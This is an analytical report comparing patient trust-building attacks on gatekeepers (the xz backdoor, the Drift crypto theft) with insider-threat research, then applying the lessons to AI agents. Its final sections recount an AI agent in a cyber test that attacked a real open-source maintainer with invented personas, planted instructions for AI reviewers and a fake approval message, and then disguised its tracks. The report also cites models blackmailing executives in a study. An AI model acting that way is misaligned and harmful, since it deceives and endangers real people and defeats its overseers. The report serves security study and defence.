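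A few days after the theft, Drift (2026) published a background update on how the attackers had probably got close to its staff. In autumn 2025, people claiming to represent a trading firm approached Drift's contributors at a large cryptocurrency conference. They knew the technology and had verifiable professional backgrounds. The two sides set up a group chat and discussed trading strategies for months. In December and January the supposed firm opened a vault, a pool of money for trading on the exchange, which involved submitting its strategy, attending working sessions with contributors and depositing more than $1 million. Its representatives kept meeting contributors in person, in several countries, through February and March.

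Michael Barnhart, an expert on North Korean hacking quoted in The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* (2026), said that people close to the investigation thought two of the three front men did not know what they were part of. If so, a contributor who met them in person might have correctly judged them honest and still have been in danger.

The checks at this stage were the forms, the working sessions and the contributors' own impressions. They tested for competence and money, and the visitors had both, so they passed in the same way a real trading firm would have.

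Trading partners often exchange software, and Drift believes the group exploited this. One contributor may have infected a computer by copying a code repository the group had shared. The group persuaded another contributor to install a test version of what it presented as its own wallet app. The group's chats and the malicious software disappeared as the theft happened.

### Approvals signed in advance

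The attackers also needed signatures. A signed transaction on Solana normally expires after about 90 seconds if nobody submits it, so a signer who makes a mistake is exposed only briefly. A feature called a durable nonce keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, which is useful for people who sign on a device that stays offline. But it also lets whoever holds the signed transaction decide when to submit it, and the signer may be unable to withdraw the approval, as BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains.

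BlockSec infers from the public ledger that on 23 March the attackers had such approvals from at least two council members. On 27 March Drift moved to a new council account because a member was changing, which made those approvals useless. By 30 March the attackers had again obtained the approvals they needed. On 1 April they waited for Drift to make a routine test withdrawal, then about a minute later submitted two transactions that made them administrators. They then had the exchange accept their own almost worthless token as collateral and withdrew real assets against it.

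Accounts differ on how the move of 27 March weakened the gate. *Drift Protocol*, published by Rekt, a site with anonymous authors, reports that the move replaced four of the five signers and lowered the threshold from three signatures to two. *Drift Exploit Raises Red Flags*, a blog post by the wallet maker OneKey, relays a news report that the threshold changed to two of five. But BlockSec writes that two signatures already met the threshold on 23 March, which implies that the move did not change it.

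The sources agree more about a second weakness. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In USD 285 Million Heist* (2026) and Choudhury's *Inside the Drift Exploit* (2026) both say the move removed a delay before administrative actions took effect. Choudhury puts such delays at 24 to 72 hours. Without the delay, the takeover became visible only after the attackers had control.

If the threshold did fall, deceiving enough signers could have become much easier. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 20% chance of deceiving any one signer and that each signer decides independently. The attackers would have a 26% chance of deceiving at least two of the five, but only a 6% chance of deceiving at least three. Real signers work together and may see requests through the same software, so their decisions aren't independent, and a third signature would probably have added less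 protection than in this example.

None of these accounts shows that the attackers caused the move. BlockSec suggests the move may have helped them by accident, because signers expect unusual administrative requests while a council is changing.

### Deceived signers or infected devices

Accounts also conflict on how the attackers got the signatures. *Why the Drift Protocol Hack Changes Everything About Web3 Security* (Collins, 2026) quotes a statement from Drift that gave the likely cause as "targeted social engineering or transaction misrepresentation". TRM Labs and BlockSec similarly describe signers approving requests that looked routine, and BlockSec adds that the attackers did not steal the signers' keys. But Security Affairs' *North Korea–linked hackers drain $285M from Drift in sophisticated attack* relays a claim by the analysis firm Elliptic that the attackers had compromised administrators'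 private keys, and Gizmodo also calls the attack a private key compromise. With the keys, the attackers could have signed by themselves, without any gatekeeper approving anything.

However, attackers can combine deception with infected devices, since an infected computer can show a harmless description of a harmful request. According to Collins, all the signers kept their keys on devices separate from their computers, but for complex requests such devices show long strings of code that nobody can realistically check. The signers would have had to trust what their computers displayed. Choudhury also thinks the infected devices probably gave the attackers a way into the signing process.

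This is the most plausible explanation, but in its April update Drift referred to infected "contributors" without saying whether they were the signers. In June, Drift reported that the security company Mandiant had conclusively attributed the attack to a North Korean group, but did not explain how the group had obtained the signatures.

The distinction affects what the case shows about slow capture. If the signers approved a request because it seemed to come from a trusted partner, six months of good relations changed their judgement at the gate. If they thought they were approving the council's own business, the good relations only helped the attackers reach their computers, and the signers might have treated the request the same way had they never met the trading firm. The attackers would still have deliberately used earned trust to defeat a gate, but the case would be poor evidence that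 trust makes gatekeepers less careful when approving requests.

### How the cases compare

| | xz | event-stream | OpenJS emails | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent building trust | 28 months before the backdoor | Little | Little | About six months |
| Cost to the attacker | Years of skilled programming, and probably several false identities | An offer of help | Some emails | Travel, intermediaries and a deposit of over $1 million |
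| Gatekeeper | One overstretched volunteer | One author who had lost interest | A foundation's council | Five signers, any two of whom could act |
| How power passed | Promotion to co-maintainer | Transfer of publishing rights | It didn't | Approvals signed in advance |
| Discovery | An outsider investigated slow logins | A user noticed suspicious code | The foundation noticed similar messages | The money disappeared |

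The xz case is the clearest example of slow capture. Collin would hardly have let a stranger publish releases, but he let Jia Tan do so after a long run of good work. This gave the attacker the gatekeeper's role, so the backdoor needed no one else's approval. The event-stream attacker got the same power with far less work, which suggests the time an attack takes depends heavily on how much the gatekeeper wants help.

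The attacker Jia Tan first merged changes directly in December 2022, about halfway through the 28-month campaign, and so had permission to change the code for the remaining 14 months. Any probation period that ended when a contributor received that permission would have ended too early.

Having more gatekeepers didn't protect Drift, but its two-signature rule was a weak form of shared approval. The OpenJS council refused, but it faced a much easier decision. These cases therefore aren't enough to show whether groups resist patient attackers better than individuals do.

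All three successful attacks were discovered only after the harmful action had passed the gate. Rekt reports that Drift's first public statement came nearly an hour after outsiders raised the first public alarm. The choice of cases partly explains this pattern, since attacks that gatekeepers stop rarely become famous. Still, a team at xz that judged its gate by whether reviewers had raised concerns would have had no warning for more than two years.

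The two operations required different kinds and amounts of resources. Jia Tan spent mainly skilled labour, while the group at Drift travelled and spent money, and may have expected to get its deposit back. Even if an operation like the one at Drift costs $2 million and the attacker recovers none of it, an attacker who can steal $285 million breaks even with one success in about 140 attempts, so a low success rate is no reason to expect attackers to give up.

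AI agents would save attackers more effort in some of these cases than in others. They could do much of Jia Tan's public work and write the supporting emails, but they can't attend a conference, so an attack like the one on Drift would still need people, at least for the meetings.

### The attempts that leave no report

Case reports leave out most attempts that failed early. A would-be attacker whose patches a maintainer ignores may stop writing, and nobody has a reason to investigate. They also leave out attempts that nobody has discovered. In January 2024, Jia Tan's attempt was still undiscovered, and Jia Tan was a productive co-maintainer with more than two years of apparently good work.

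These gaps make it impossible to calculate a success rate. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 85 fail unnoticed, 10 win access and remain undiscovered, and 5 win access and end in a known attack. The public record would contain only those last five cases, all of which won access, even though the true success rate was 15%. The same record would also be compatible with a success rate of 5% or 90%, depending on how many of the other 95 attempts won access without being discovered.

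Public attention also affects which attempts people report. Within 17 days of Freund's public warning, the two foundations described suspicious approaches to three projects. Such approaches may be common and usually go unreported. Worried people may also have read clumsy but honest requests as attacks after xz.

One company, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, has published a count of failed attempts against it. Binance lost $6.3 billion in October 2026 to what it said were North Korean hackers, though North Korea denies responsibility. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts during the year. That would make about one success in 58, but the count covers only attempts that Binance noticed. They included fake job interviews, so not all were long efforts to win someone's trust.

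Investigators also read earlier events differently once they know the outcome. Cox marks some of Jia Tan's actions, including the changes to the automatic testing, as possibly innocent, but they are on the timeline only because a backdoor followed. Many honest new maintainers take over bug reports, move a project's website or ask distributions to adopt a new version. To learn whether such behaviour is a useful warning sign, someone would have to count how often it occurs in projects where nothing went wrong.

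### Slow attacks against quick ones

Most attackers probably steal a password or key and act at once, so a company with a limited security budget might object that these cases are exotic. The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm in waves, while well-documented cases of slow trust-building, like xz, are rare.

The figures for cryptocurrency are better than those for open source, but they don't separate slow attacks from quick ones. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026) counts 185 incidents from the start of 2026, before the Binance theft, with total losses of about $1.1 billion. Drift was one of those incidents and accounted for roughly a quarter of the losses.

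The imbalance is even greater in Elliptic's figures from early April. Elliptic counted Drift as the year's 18th theft with links to North Korea and put the total for all 18 at more than $300 million. If the total was $310 million, the other 17 thefts averaged about $1.4 million each, and Drift lost around 200 times as much. Defenders who want to limit total losses can't ignore slow attacks just because they are rare.

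One theft shouldn't carry too much weight, however. The same *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* lists a $291 million theft from another project, KelpDAO, slightly larger than the Drift theft. If that attack was quick, only one of the two largest losses in the count came from a slow attack.

The Binance theft was larger than all 185 incidents together and is just as hard to classify. The company's chief executive called it a "months-long campaign". It began in June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. The attackers then spent months compromising devices and internal systems. The attack was slow, and the published account mentions deception through fake recruitment interviews, but not a gatekeeper who came to trust someone over time.

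The categories in crime statistics can also hide the role of approval. Rekt cites a figure that private key compromises, a label that suggests simple credential theft, accounted for 88% of all cryptocurrency stolen in the first quarter of 2025. That figure almost certainly includes the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit that quarter, the largest on record at the time. The security firm Cyvers, quoted by DL News, described the root problem at both Bybit and Drift as "signers unknowingly approving malicious transactions". Much of the 88% may therefore have passed through a working gate with valid approvals, although this doesn't show that the attackers had spent months earning trust.

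The balance between quick theft and slow capture can also change. Drift's signers kept their keys on separate devices, and on the most plausible account the attackers went after the signers' approvals because the keys were hard to steal. As more companies protect their keys this way, attackers may have more reason to target the people who hold them. But a group that can still buy a stolen password has no reason to spend six months building trust at conferences. The Hacker News (2026) lists the compromise of the npm package Axios among recent North Korean operations that began with social engineering, so even attacks on software credentials sometimes start with deceiving a person.

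The counts probably miss some slow attacks. For the first few days after the Drift theft, the attack appeared from the public ledger to have taken weeks at most to prepare. The company discovered the six months of meetings only by examining its contributors' devices and old conversations. A firm that loses $1 million may never pay for such an investigation, and its loss would then be counted as a quick theft even if someone had spent six months preparing it. The same bias makes large thefts look slower than small ones, because investigators look further back when more money is missing.

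## What insider-threat research shows about trusted staff

Jia Tan worked for more than a year before getting permission to change the xz code directly, while an employee may get similar access in the first week. Governments and companies have studied insiders for decades and have far more cases to learn from than anyone who studies takeovers of open-source projects. But they mostly lack comparable information about trusted people who never did anything wrong.

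### Cases without a comparison group

CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has one of the best-known collections of insider-threat cases. It began with 150 cases from a joint study with the US Secret Service, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*. The collection held more than 700 cases by the time of the institute's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Fourth Edition* (2012), and CERT's technical director for insider threats later told the radio station WESA that the team had recorded 1,300. Researchers search the cases for behaviour or computer activity that an employer could have noticed earlier.

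Collections of insider-threat cases include only those that someone discovered and that left a record. The figures in Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) come mostly from US federal criminal courts and leave out cases that a court dismissed or the parties settled.

Many insider cases never reach court. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys investigators about frauds people committed against their employers, whether or not anyone went to court. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, which covers 2,402 cases, 46% of employers did not refer the case to law enforcement, and 35% of those gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. The survey is also selective, because each investigator reports only the largest case they had investigated since January 2024.

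Research on spies has a similar problem, with even fewer cases. Much of it comes from PERSEREC, the US defence department's personnel security centre. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* draws on 35 years of studies there and elsewhere to argue that employers need to understand people as well as technology. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), cite figures on 24 convicted American spies, of whom 20 had difficulties with alcohol. To use drinking as a warning sign, an employer would also need to know how many of the spies' honest colleagues had similar difficulties.

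Bad experiences at work are also useful as a warning only if they are much less common among employees in general. Shaw and Sellers cite an analysis by Rhiannon Weaver in which 92% of insiders had at least one, such as a poor review or a conflict with colleagues, before they gave secrets to a foreign government. If half of all employees had such an experience over the same period (an invented figure), it would be only 1.8 times as common among the spies, and if nine in ten did, it would be almost useless as a warning.

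### The critical-path model

Shaw and Sellers used such cases to model how a troubled employee becomes dangerous. People bring predispositions to a job, such as a history of breaking rules, a condition that affects their judgement, or contacts with the organisation's adversaries. Debt, bereavement or a demotion then puts them under stress. They begin to worry others, for example by arguing with colleagues or breaking security rules. The organisation responds badly, either by ignoring the signs or by acting so harshly that it makes matters worse. The risk grows as these factors accumulate, but most people with some of them never do harm, and a good response can stop someone from progressing towards it.

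One example from this research is Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who gave a huge number of classified documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Manning had long-standing ties to hackers, came from a disrupted family and had been bullied. The Army reprimanded Manning for posting a video of the inside of a secure facility, and Manning reacted violently to counselling about performance. The Army had ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge Manning and psychologists' advice not to send Manning abroad. After demoting Manning, it took away Manning's weapon but left access to classified information in place.

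The model is useful for this kind of review because it identifies points where someone could have acted. Predicting who will be next is much harder, and Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that the field's ability to do so is "not well established". They report that the factors tend to appear in roughly the model's order, but they cite Weaver's unpublished manuscript for this and later list the order as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

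In a later pilot study, the model's developers gave employees in good standing an average risk score of 14.8, people referred for investigation 27.0 and known offenders 51.7. The gap is large, but the offenders' cases came from archives. Investigators uncover an offender's debts, drinking and quarrels after the act, and nobody looks as hard at an employee in good standing. The averages also don't show how many innocent people score as high as an offender.

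Shaw, in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, describes a scoring tool that takes about two hours per case and a 20-minute version whose scores correlate closely with the longer tool's. Different people using the longer tool also tend to reach similar scores. This is evidence that people can apply the critical pathway model consistently, but their scores could still all be wrong. Shaw has also added company mergers, changes of leadership and events like the COVID-19 pandemic to the model's list of stresses. These may be real causes, but they also affect thousands of honest employees, so they are more useful for explaining known cases than for finding undetected ones.

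Even an accurate score would flag mostly innocent people, because serious insider acts are rare. Suppose 10 of an employer's 100,000 staff will do serious harm, and a score flags eight of them along with 5% of everyone else. That 5% is about 5,000 innocent people, so only about one in 600 of those flagged would be dangerous.

Shaw and Sellers recommend using the model to assess people who have already come to the attention of security staff, and in that group a flag is more likely to be correct. If one in 20 of them were dangerous and the score were equally accurate, nearly half of the people it flagged would be dangerous. The score would probably be less accurate, though, because innocent people often come to attention for the same behaviour that the model counts.

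A patient attacker might not get a high score. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". This may describe most spies and saboteurs who acted by choice, but it can't be true of everyone an attacker deceives or threatens. Someone who joined an organisation to betray it would also try hard to seem well-adjusted.

### How outsiders recruit staff

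Intelligence services usually describe recruitment as gradual. An officer finds someone with useful access, learns what that person wants or fears, builds a relationship and only then asks for something. Shaw gives Clayton Lonetree, a young US Marine who guarded the embassy in Moscow in the 1980s, as an example of a naive insider. Lonetree began a relationship with a Soviet woman, who introduced him to a KGB officer she said was her uncle.

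Weaver's figures suggest that an insider's circumstances can still change after first contact with a foreign government. About 78% of the insiders had a bad experience at work before that contact, and 92% had one before they handed over secrets, so for roughly one in seven the first such experience came in between. An employer who had handled that experience better might have had a chance to prevent the betrayal, although the figures can't show that the experience caused it.

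Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who were among the most damaging insiders, both offered their services to Moscow without being cultivated first. Ames was short of money, while a Justice Department report attributed Hanssen's decision partly to low self-esteem and a wish to be a "player" in espionage.

Some trusted staff act only under threat. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a 2004 robbery in Northern Ireland in which thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank. Two managers had to work together to open the vault, so the thieves kidnapped the families of both. Vetting the managers could not have prevented this, and requiring two people did not help because the thieves could threaten both.

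Fraud investigators see a commercial version of recruitment. In ACFE's survey, 17% of offenders had an unusually close association with a supplier or customer. The median loss in those cases was $300,000, compared with $104,000 overall. A supplier who befriends an invoice approver to get false invoices through is attempting slow capture. But the survey doesn't show who approached whom, and many honest buyers are also close to their suppliers.

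### Trusted bodyguards and ignored warnings

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for managers of nuclear sites and drew its ten lessons from failures at places such as intelligence agencies, military bases and banks. One lesson is that organisations with carefully chosen staff tend to think insider threats happen elsewhere. Another is that managers expect someone to report obvious warning signs, but colleagues often have reasons not to.

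Their main example of misplaced confidence in vetted staff is the assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. In June 1984 Gandhi ordered an operation against Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple in Amritsar. After death threats, officials added guards at her residence. The officer in charge later said they had planned for an attack from outside and not expected one from inside the house. When other officials proposed moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, Gandhi refused, because removing people from one community would have undermined her claim to be secular. On 31 October two Sikh guards killed her. One was newly assigned, and the other was a long-standing bodyguard and her favourite.

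In Sobel's model, a person's motives are hidden but don't change. The older guard's motives probably did change, so his years of sincere loyalty were poor evidence of what he would do after June. Adding guards gave no protection either, because one of the new guards joined the plot. The officials' proposal would still have treated many loyal guards as suspects because of their religion, so the case doesn't show that the proposal was right.

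In the second case, the Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. Over several years, he had told colleagues and superiors that suicide bombing was justified and had defended Osama bin Laden. The FBI had also obtained emails between him and a suspected terrorist.

Several people could have acted against Hasan, but each had a reason not to. Removing an officer was slow and difficult, and the Army was short of psychiatrists. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim colleague for his political statements would look discriminatory. Hasan's superiors at Walter Reed, the hospital where he worked, also knew that he would soon move to Fort Hood, where another command would be responsible for him. They gave him good evaluations despite his poor work. Army staff used the phrase "packaged for export" for the practice of writing good reviews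 of weak officers so that another command would take them.

These evaluations later misled another gatekeeper. Two offices of an FBI-led counterterrorism group each thought the other was following Hasan's emails, but neither was. An official in one office looked into the emails by reading Hasan's evaluations, which were all positive, and decided the emails were part of a research project. Nobody interviewed Hasan or spoke to his colleagues. People who wanted to avoid trouble, not Hasan himself, had created this false track record, and the official treated it as independent evidence.

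Inquiries like these can show how a warning got lost, which surveys rarely can. But Bunn and Sagan chose cases that ended badly, and they note that serious insider problems are fairly rare. Many organisations must have ignored similar signs without anything happening. Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of people who sabotaged computer systems, 97% of whom had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. That study has the same limitation, because it didn't count how many harmless employees had also worried someone.

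### Long service, job rotation and compulsory leave

In ACFE's fraud survey, which gives the clearest figures on length of service, fraudsters who had worked for their employer longer caused larger losses.

| Time with the employer | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 10% | $50,000 | $10,000 to $240,000 |
| 1 to 5 years | 45% | $100,000 | $20,000 to $494,000 |
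| 6 to 10 years | 23% | $138,000 | $30,000 to $984,000 |
| More than 10 years | 21% | $200,000 | $32,000 to $1,100,000 |

Managers may check long-serving staff less because they trust them, but the table is also consistent with other explanations. Long-serving staff tend to hold higher positions, and position makes an even larger difference to losses. The median loss was $50,000 for ordinary employees, $125,000 for managers and $475,000 for owners and executives. Long-serving staff also know the organisation's weaknesses better. Trust that grows steadily with time is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in banking and financial services the median loss rose from $30,000 in the first year of service to $125,000 in the next few years, but only to $150,000 after ten years.

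The table also doesn't show who is most likely to commit fraud. People with up to five years' service committed 55% of the frauds, but they may also make up about 55% of the workforce.

Job rotation and compulsory leave are meant to stop one person from controlling the same work indefinitely. Someone who hides a theft by altering the accounts every week can't easily continue while a colleague is doing the job. In the survey, 27% of victims had such a policy. Their median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 for the others, and the frauds against them typically lasted 8 months instead of 12. ACFE also lists refusal to take holidays among the warning signs with the highest median losses, at $250,000.

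These differences probably exaggerate the policy's effect, because employers that rotate staff are likely to have other protections too. Only 8% of the victims with fewer than 100 employees had the policy, compared with 32% of larger ones, and the larger ones were also more likely to have every other control in the survey. All 18 controls were associated with lower losses, by an average of 37%. If each independently cut losses by that much, an employer with all 18 would reduce a $128,000 loss to about $30, which is implausible.

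Rotation could also lower the median without preventing any fraud. If a replacement notices small thefts that other employers never discover, those cases enter the data and bring the median down. Finding small thefts is useful, but a lower median doesn't mean that total damage fell by half. To measure the effect of rotation properly, an employer would have to introduce it in some randomly chosen departments and compare their total losses with those of the rest.

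### People hired under false identities

Some insiders are hostile before they are hired. North Korea has placed remote technology workers at American companies under false identities to earn money for its government. In June 2025, the US Justice Department announced actions across 16 states in which authorities seized 29 financial accounts, 21 fraudulent websites and about 200 computers. According to the department, further guilty pleas followed that November, when an FBI official urged companies to vet remote workers more carefully.

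The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from April 2026, describes one operation in which North Korean workers used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. They earned more than $5 million over several years. Their helpers ran "laptop farms" that made the workers appear to be in the United States.

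This averages around $50,000 per company, which looks more like wages than the proceeds of a major theft, so many of the workers may simply have done the job. But according to a later Justice Department release, such workers have also stolen confidential data and extorted money from US companies. A worker who has spent a year writing good code has the access to do so whenever the government behind them wants something other than wages.

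Background checks are weak protection here, because a check on a stolen identity describes the identity's real owner. They also reveal little about most ordinary offenders. Employers in ACFE's survey had checked 64% of the offenders before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found nothing wrong. That figure is high partly because applicants who fail a check often don't get hired, so it doesn't mean checks are useless, but passing one is poor evidence that somebody needs no supervision.

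The official figures cover only operations that investigators uncovered, and they don't show how many of the workers had the authority to approve other people's changes. The cases prove that people can get trusted access under false identities on a large scale, but they are weaker evidence that employers then promoted these workers to roles with that authority.

### What carries over to AI agents

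Much of the research on why people betray their employers does not apply directly to agents, which have no debts, family or career, and no reason to resent a missed promotion. However, some situations can affect agents in a way similar to stress. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 AI models to work in fictional companies. A plan to replace the model, or a conflict between its goals and the company's, was enough to lead some models to blackmail an executive or leak documents, without any history of grievance.

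*Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (Gomez, 2025) applied the critical-path model to the blackmail scenario. Gomez treated the threat of replacement as a source of stress and gave the agent a channel for raising concerns, which guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Across ten models, the average blackmail rate fell from 39% to about 1%. This suggests the organisation's response can matter for agents as well as people. But the scenario was artificial and the threat was immediate, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that patiently builds a gatekeeper's trust.

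The findings about supervisors apply more easily to AI agents, because the supervisors are still people with the same weaknesses. In the Fort Hood case, two offices each relied on the other to watch the same man. A maintainer and an AI reviewer can fail in the same way if the maintainer assumes the AI has checked for security flaws and the AI's operator assumes the maintainer will.

Bunn and Sagan also describe a 2012 break-in by three protesters at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and guards had grown tired of checking them. When the protesters hammered on the wall of a building that held weapons-grade uranium, guards inside took the noise for construction work. The guards' response resembles approval fatigue in people who review AI agents' actions.

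The comparison with an employee's length of service partly applies to AI agents. An agent can gain access over time as users save rules that let it act without asking, much as an employee gains access through promotion. However, a company may replace the model behind an agent while keeping the agent's name and permissions, so the new model inherits trust that was based on the old model's behavior.

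Job rotation would need a different design for AI agents, because giving the work to another copy of the same model would add little when both copies might overlook or conceal the same things. Giving it to a different model, or to a person who had not worked with the agent before, would be a better test. Rotating the human approvers might also help, since a new approver has no history with the agent. But a newcomer may find it harder to recognise an unusual request, and at Drift the attackers may have benefited from a change of signers.

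AI agents could conspire more easily than people. A dishonest employee who wants help has to approach a colleague, who may refuse or report the request. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of attacks on banks and financial firms in which other people knew something specific about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases. Copies of one model might behave the same way without communicating, so approval from two copies is much weaker protection than approval from two people who don't know each other.

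Good intentions are also not enough to make an agent safe. The managers at the Northern Bank helped the thieves because of a threat to their families, and prompt injection can make an agent with no hostile goal serve an attacker. Limits on what any one person or agent can do would help in both cases, even if nobody could tell that someone else was in control.

Research on agents could also avoid the main weakness of insider research. An employer can't record everything its honest staff do and say, but a company can log an agent's ordinary sessions and compare them with the few that ended in harm. Suppose an agent hid a failed test from its user in 40% of the harmful sessions. Hiding a failed test would be a useful warning sign if it happened in 2% of the ordinary sessions, but almost worthless if it happened in 35% of them.

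## Incidents in which AI agents worked on human reviewers

In July 2026 an AI agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The agent was taking part in a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that studies the risks of new AI models. Investigators of the xz attack had little more than Jia Tan's emails and code, but AISI also had the agent's written reasoning.

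### A cybersecurity test that reached real people

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, staff wanted to measure the most the models could do, so they gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking. The public can't use the models in this form.

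In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. Nearly all involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The count of nine runs comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). By that count, Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are rough because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and used accounts that others had left behind. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent's sustained effort.

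That agent's run lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that it searched the internet for terms connected with the fictional network and found a real project that matched by coincidence. The agent wrongly concluded that the simulated network would install the project's next release, and that any malicious code it got into the project would therefore reach the network.

The agent looked up the project's maintainers, created accounts under invented names and submitted a pull request with malicious code, which it presented as a bug fix. It also emailed the maintainers and sent five file transfers under false identities. Two of the transfers carried harmful code, and the agent used the other three to urge the maintainer to merge the change and release it. AISI couldn't establish whether anyone opened the transfers.

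The agent also tried to influence AI reviewers by planting instructions for any coding assistant that might read the project's pages. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) describes, also shows a fake automated message telling the next AI agent that the change had already been approved. A maintainer's assistant that accepted the message might have treated the approval gate as passed.

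### How a student and the maintainer stopped it

A bystander, Sinan Can Demir, noticed the pull request and warned publicly that it contained malware. Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, had failed to get an internship and was looking for open-source projects to help with.

As Reuters (2026) reports, the agent replied through its first account that the change was harmless. A second account, posing as an engineer in Germany called Lena Brandt, then claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The agent had planned to leave a few minutes between the two replies "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to AISI's summary of its reasoning. The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification.

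Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help assess it. The test and Claude both confirmed his suspicion. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* adds that he also found the instructions the agent had planted for coding assistants. Meanwhile, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, said the malicious code was left over from private testing, and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer agreed with Demir and closed the pull request "for security reasons".

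The maintainer refused the change, but only after a stranger had publicly explained what was wrong with it. This is limited evidence for human review, because nobody knows whether the maintainer would have found the problem alone. Demir was there by luck, much as Freund was when he found the xz backdoor. Demir's test also carried some risk, because running the code gave the agent brief access to his isolated environment, although the agent obtained no credentials and didn't get out. AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

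Demir settled the argument in a more encouraging way, by running the code. Two accounts disagreed with him, so anyone counting opinions would have sided with the agent, but the evidence from running the code didn't depend on how many reviewers were invented.

AISI's own staff found out because, on the morning of 28 July, their general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Until then, no dedicated monitoring had covered the agents' actions.

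The agent in this incident relied on pressure and invented support rather than slow capture. No published account describes it doing honest work for the project first, so the maintainer had no reason to trust it. Someone probably used the same tactics at xz through the accounts of Kumar and Ens, but those accounts supported a contributor who had already sent useful patches for months.

### Why the agent did it

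AISI's main explanation is that the agent was trying to complete its task. It had not been told to deceive anyone, and deception was one of the methods it found when easier ones failed.

The task was already hard, and in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs staff made it harder by mistakenly giving the agent the instructions for the other range, which ruled out the intended way into the network. An agent that obeyed them could reasonably conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution. The mistake probably contributed to the agent's behaviour but can't fully explain it, because AISI found similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

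Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes AISI acknowledging that nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering, which is a recognised part of hacking. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Still, a human security tester with the same instructions would probably have understood that a stranger's software project was not part of the exercise.

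AISI later ran experiments that help show how much a rule would have mattered. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the point just before the agent submitted its pull request. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier part of an agent's log with a summary, because a model can process only a limited amount of text. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the internet so that the model couldn't harm anyone.

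Mythos 5 kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. With an added section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit rule would therefore probably have prevented most such attacks, as AISI's explanation implies, but not all. Because there were so few runs, the true attack rate with that section could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

The same experiment bears on whether the agent thought the maintainer was real. During the incident, it called the people it was targeting "personas" and often wrote that they were simulated. If it had sincerely believed this, better information should have stopped it. But the added information changed the model's answers much more than its actions. After about four edits, when the researchers asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked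 when they let it resume the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". For example, the model noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent too, though many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

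The researchers also note that every invalid argument they saw supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence because the maintainer was real, and a poor argument for a true conclusion is easier to overlook. The researchers also compiled the list of 15 invalid arguments themselves. More generally, they acknowledge that the model's reasoning and answers both come from the system under investigation and are hard to verify.

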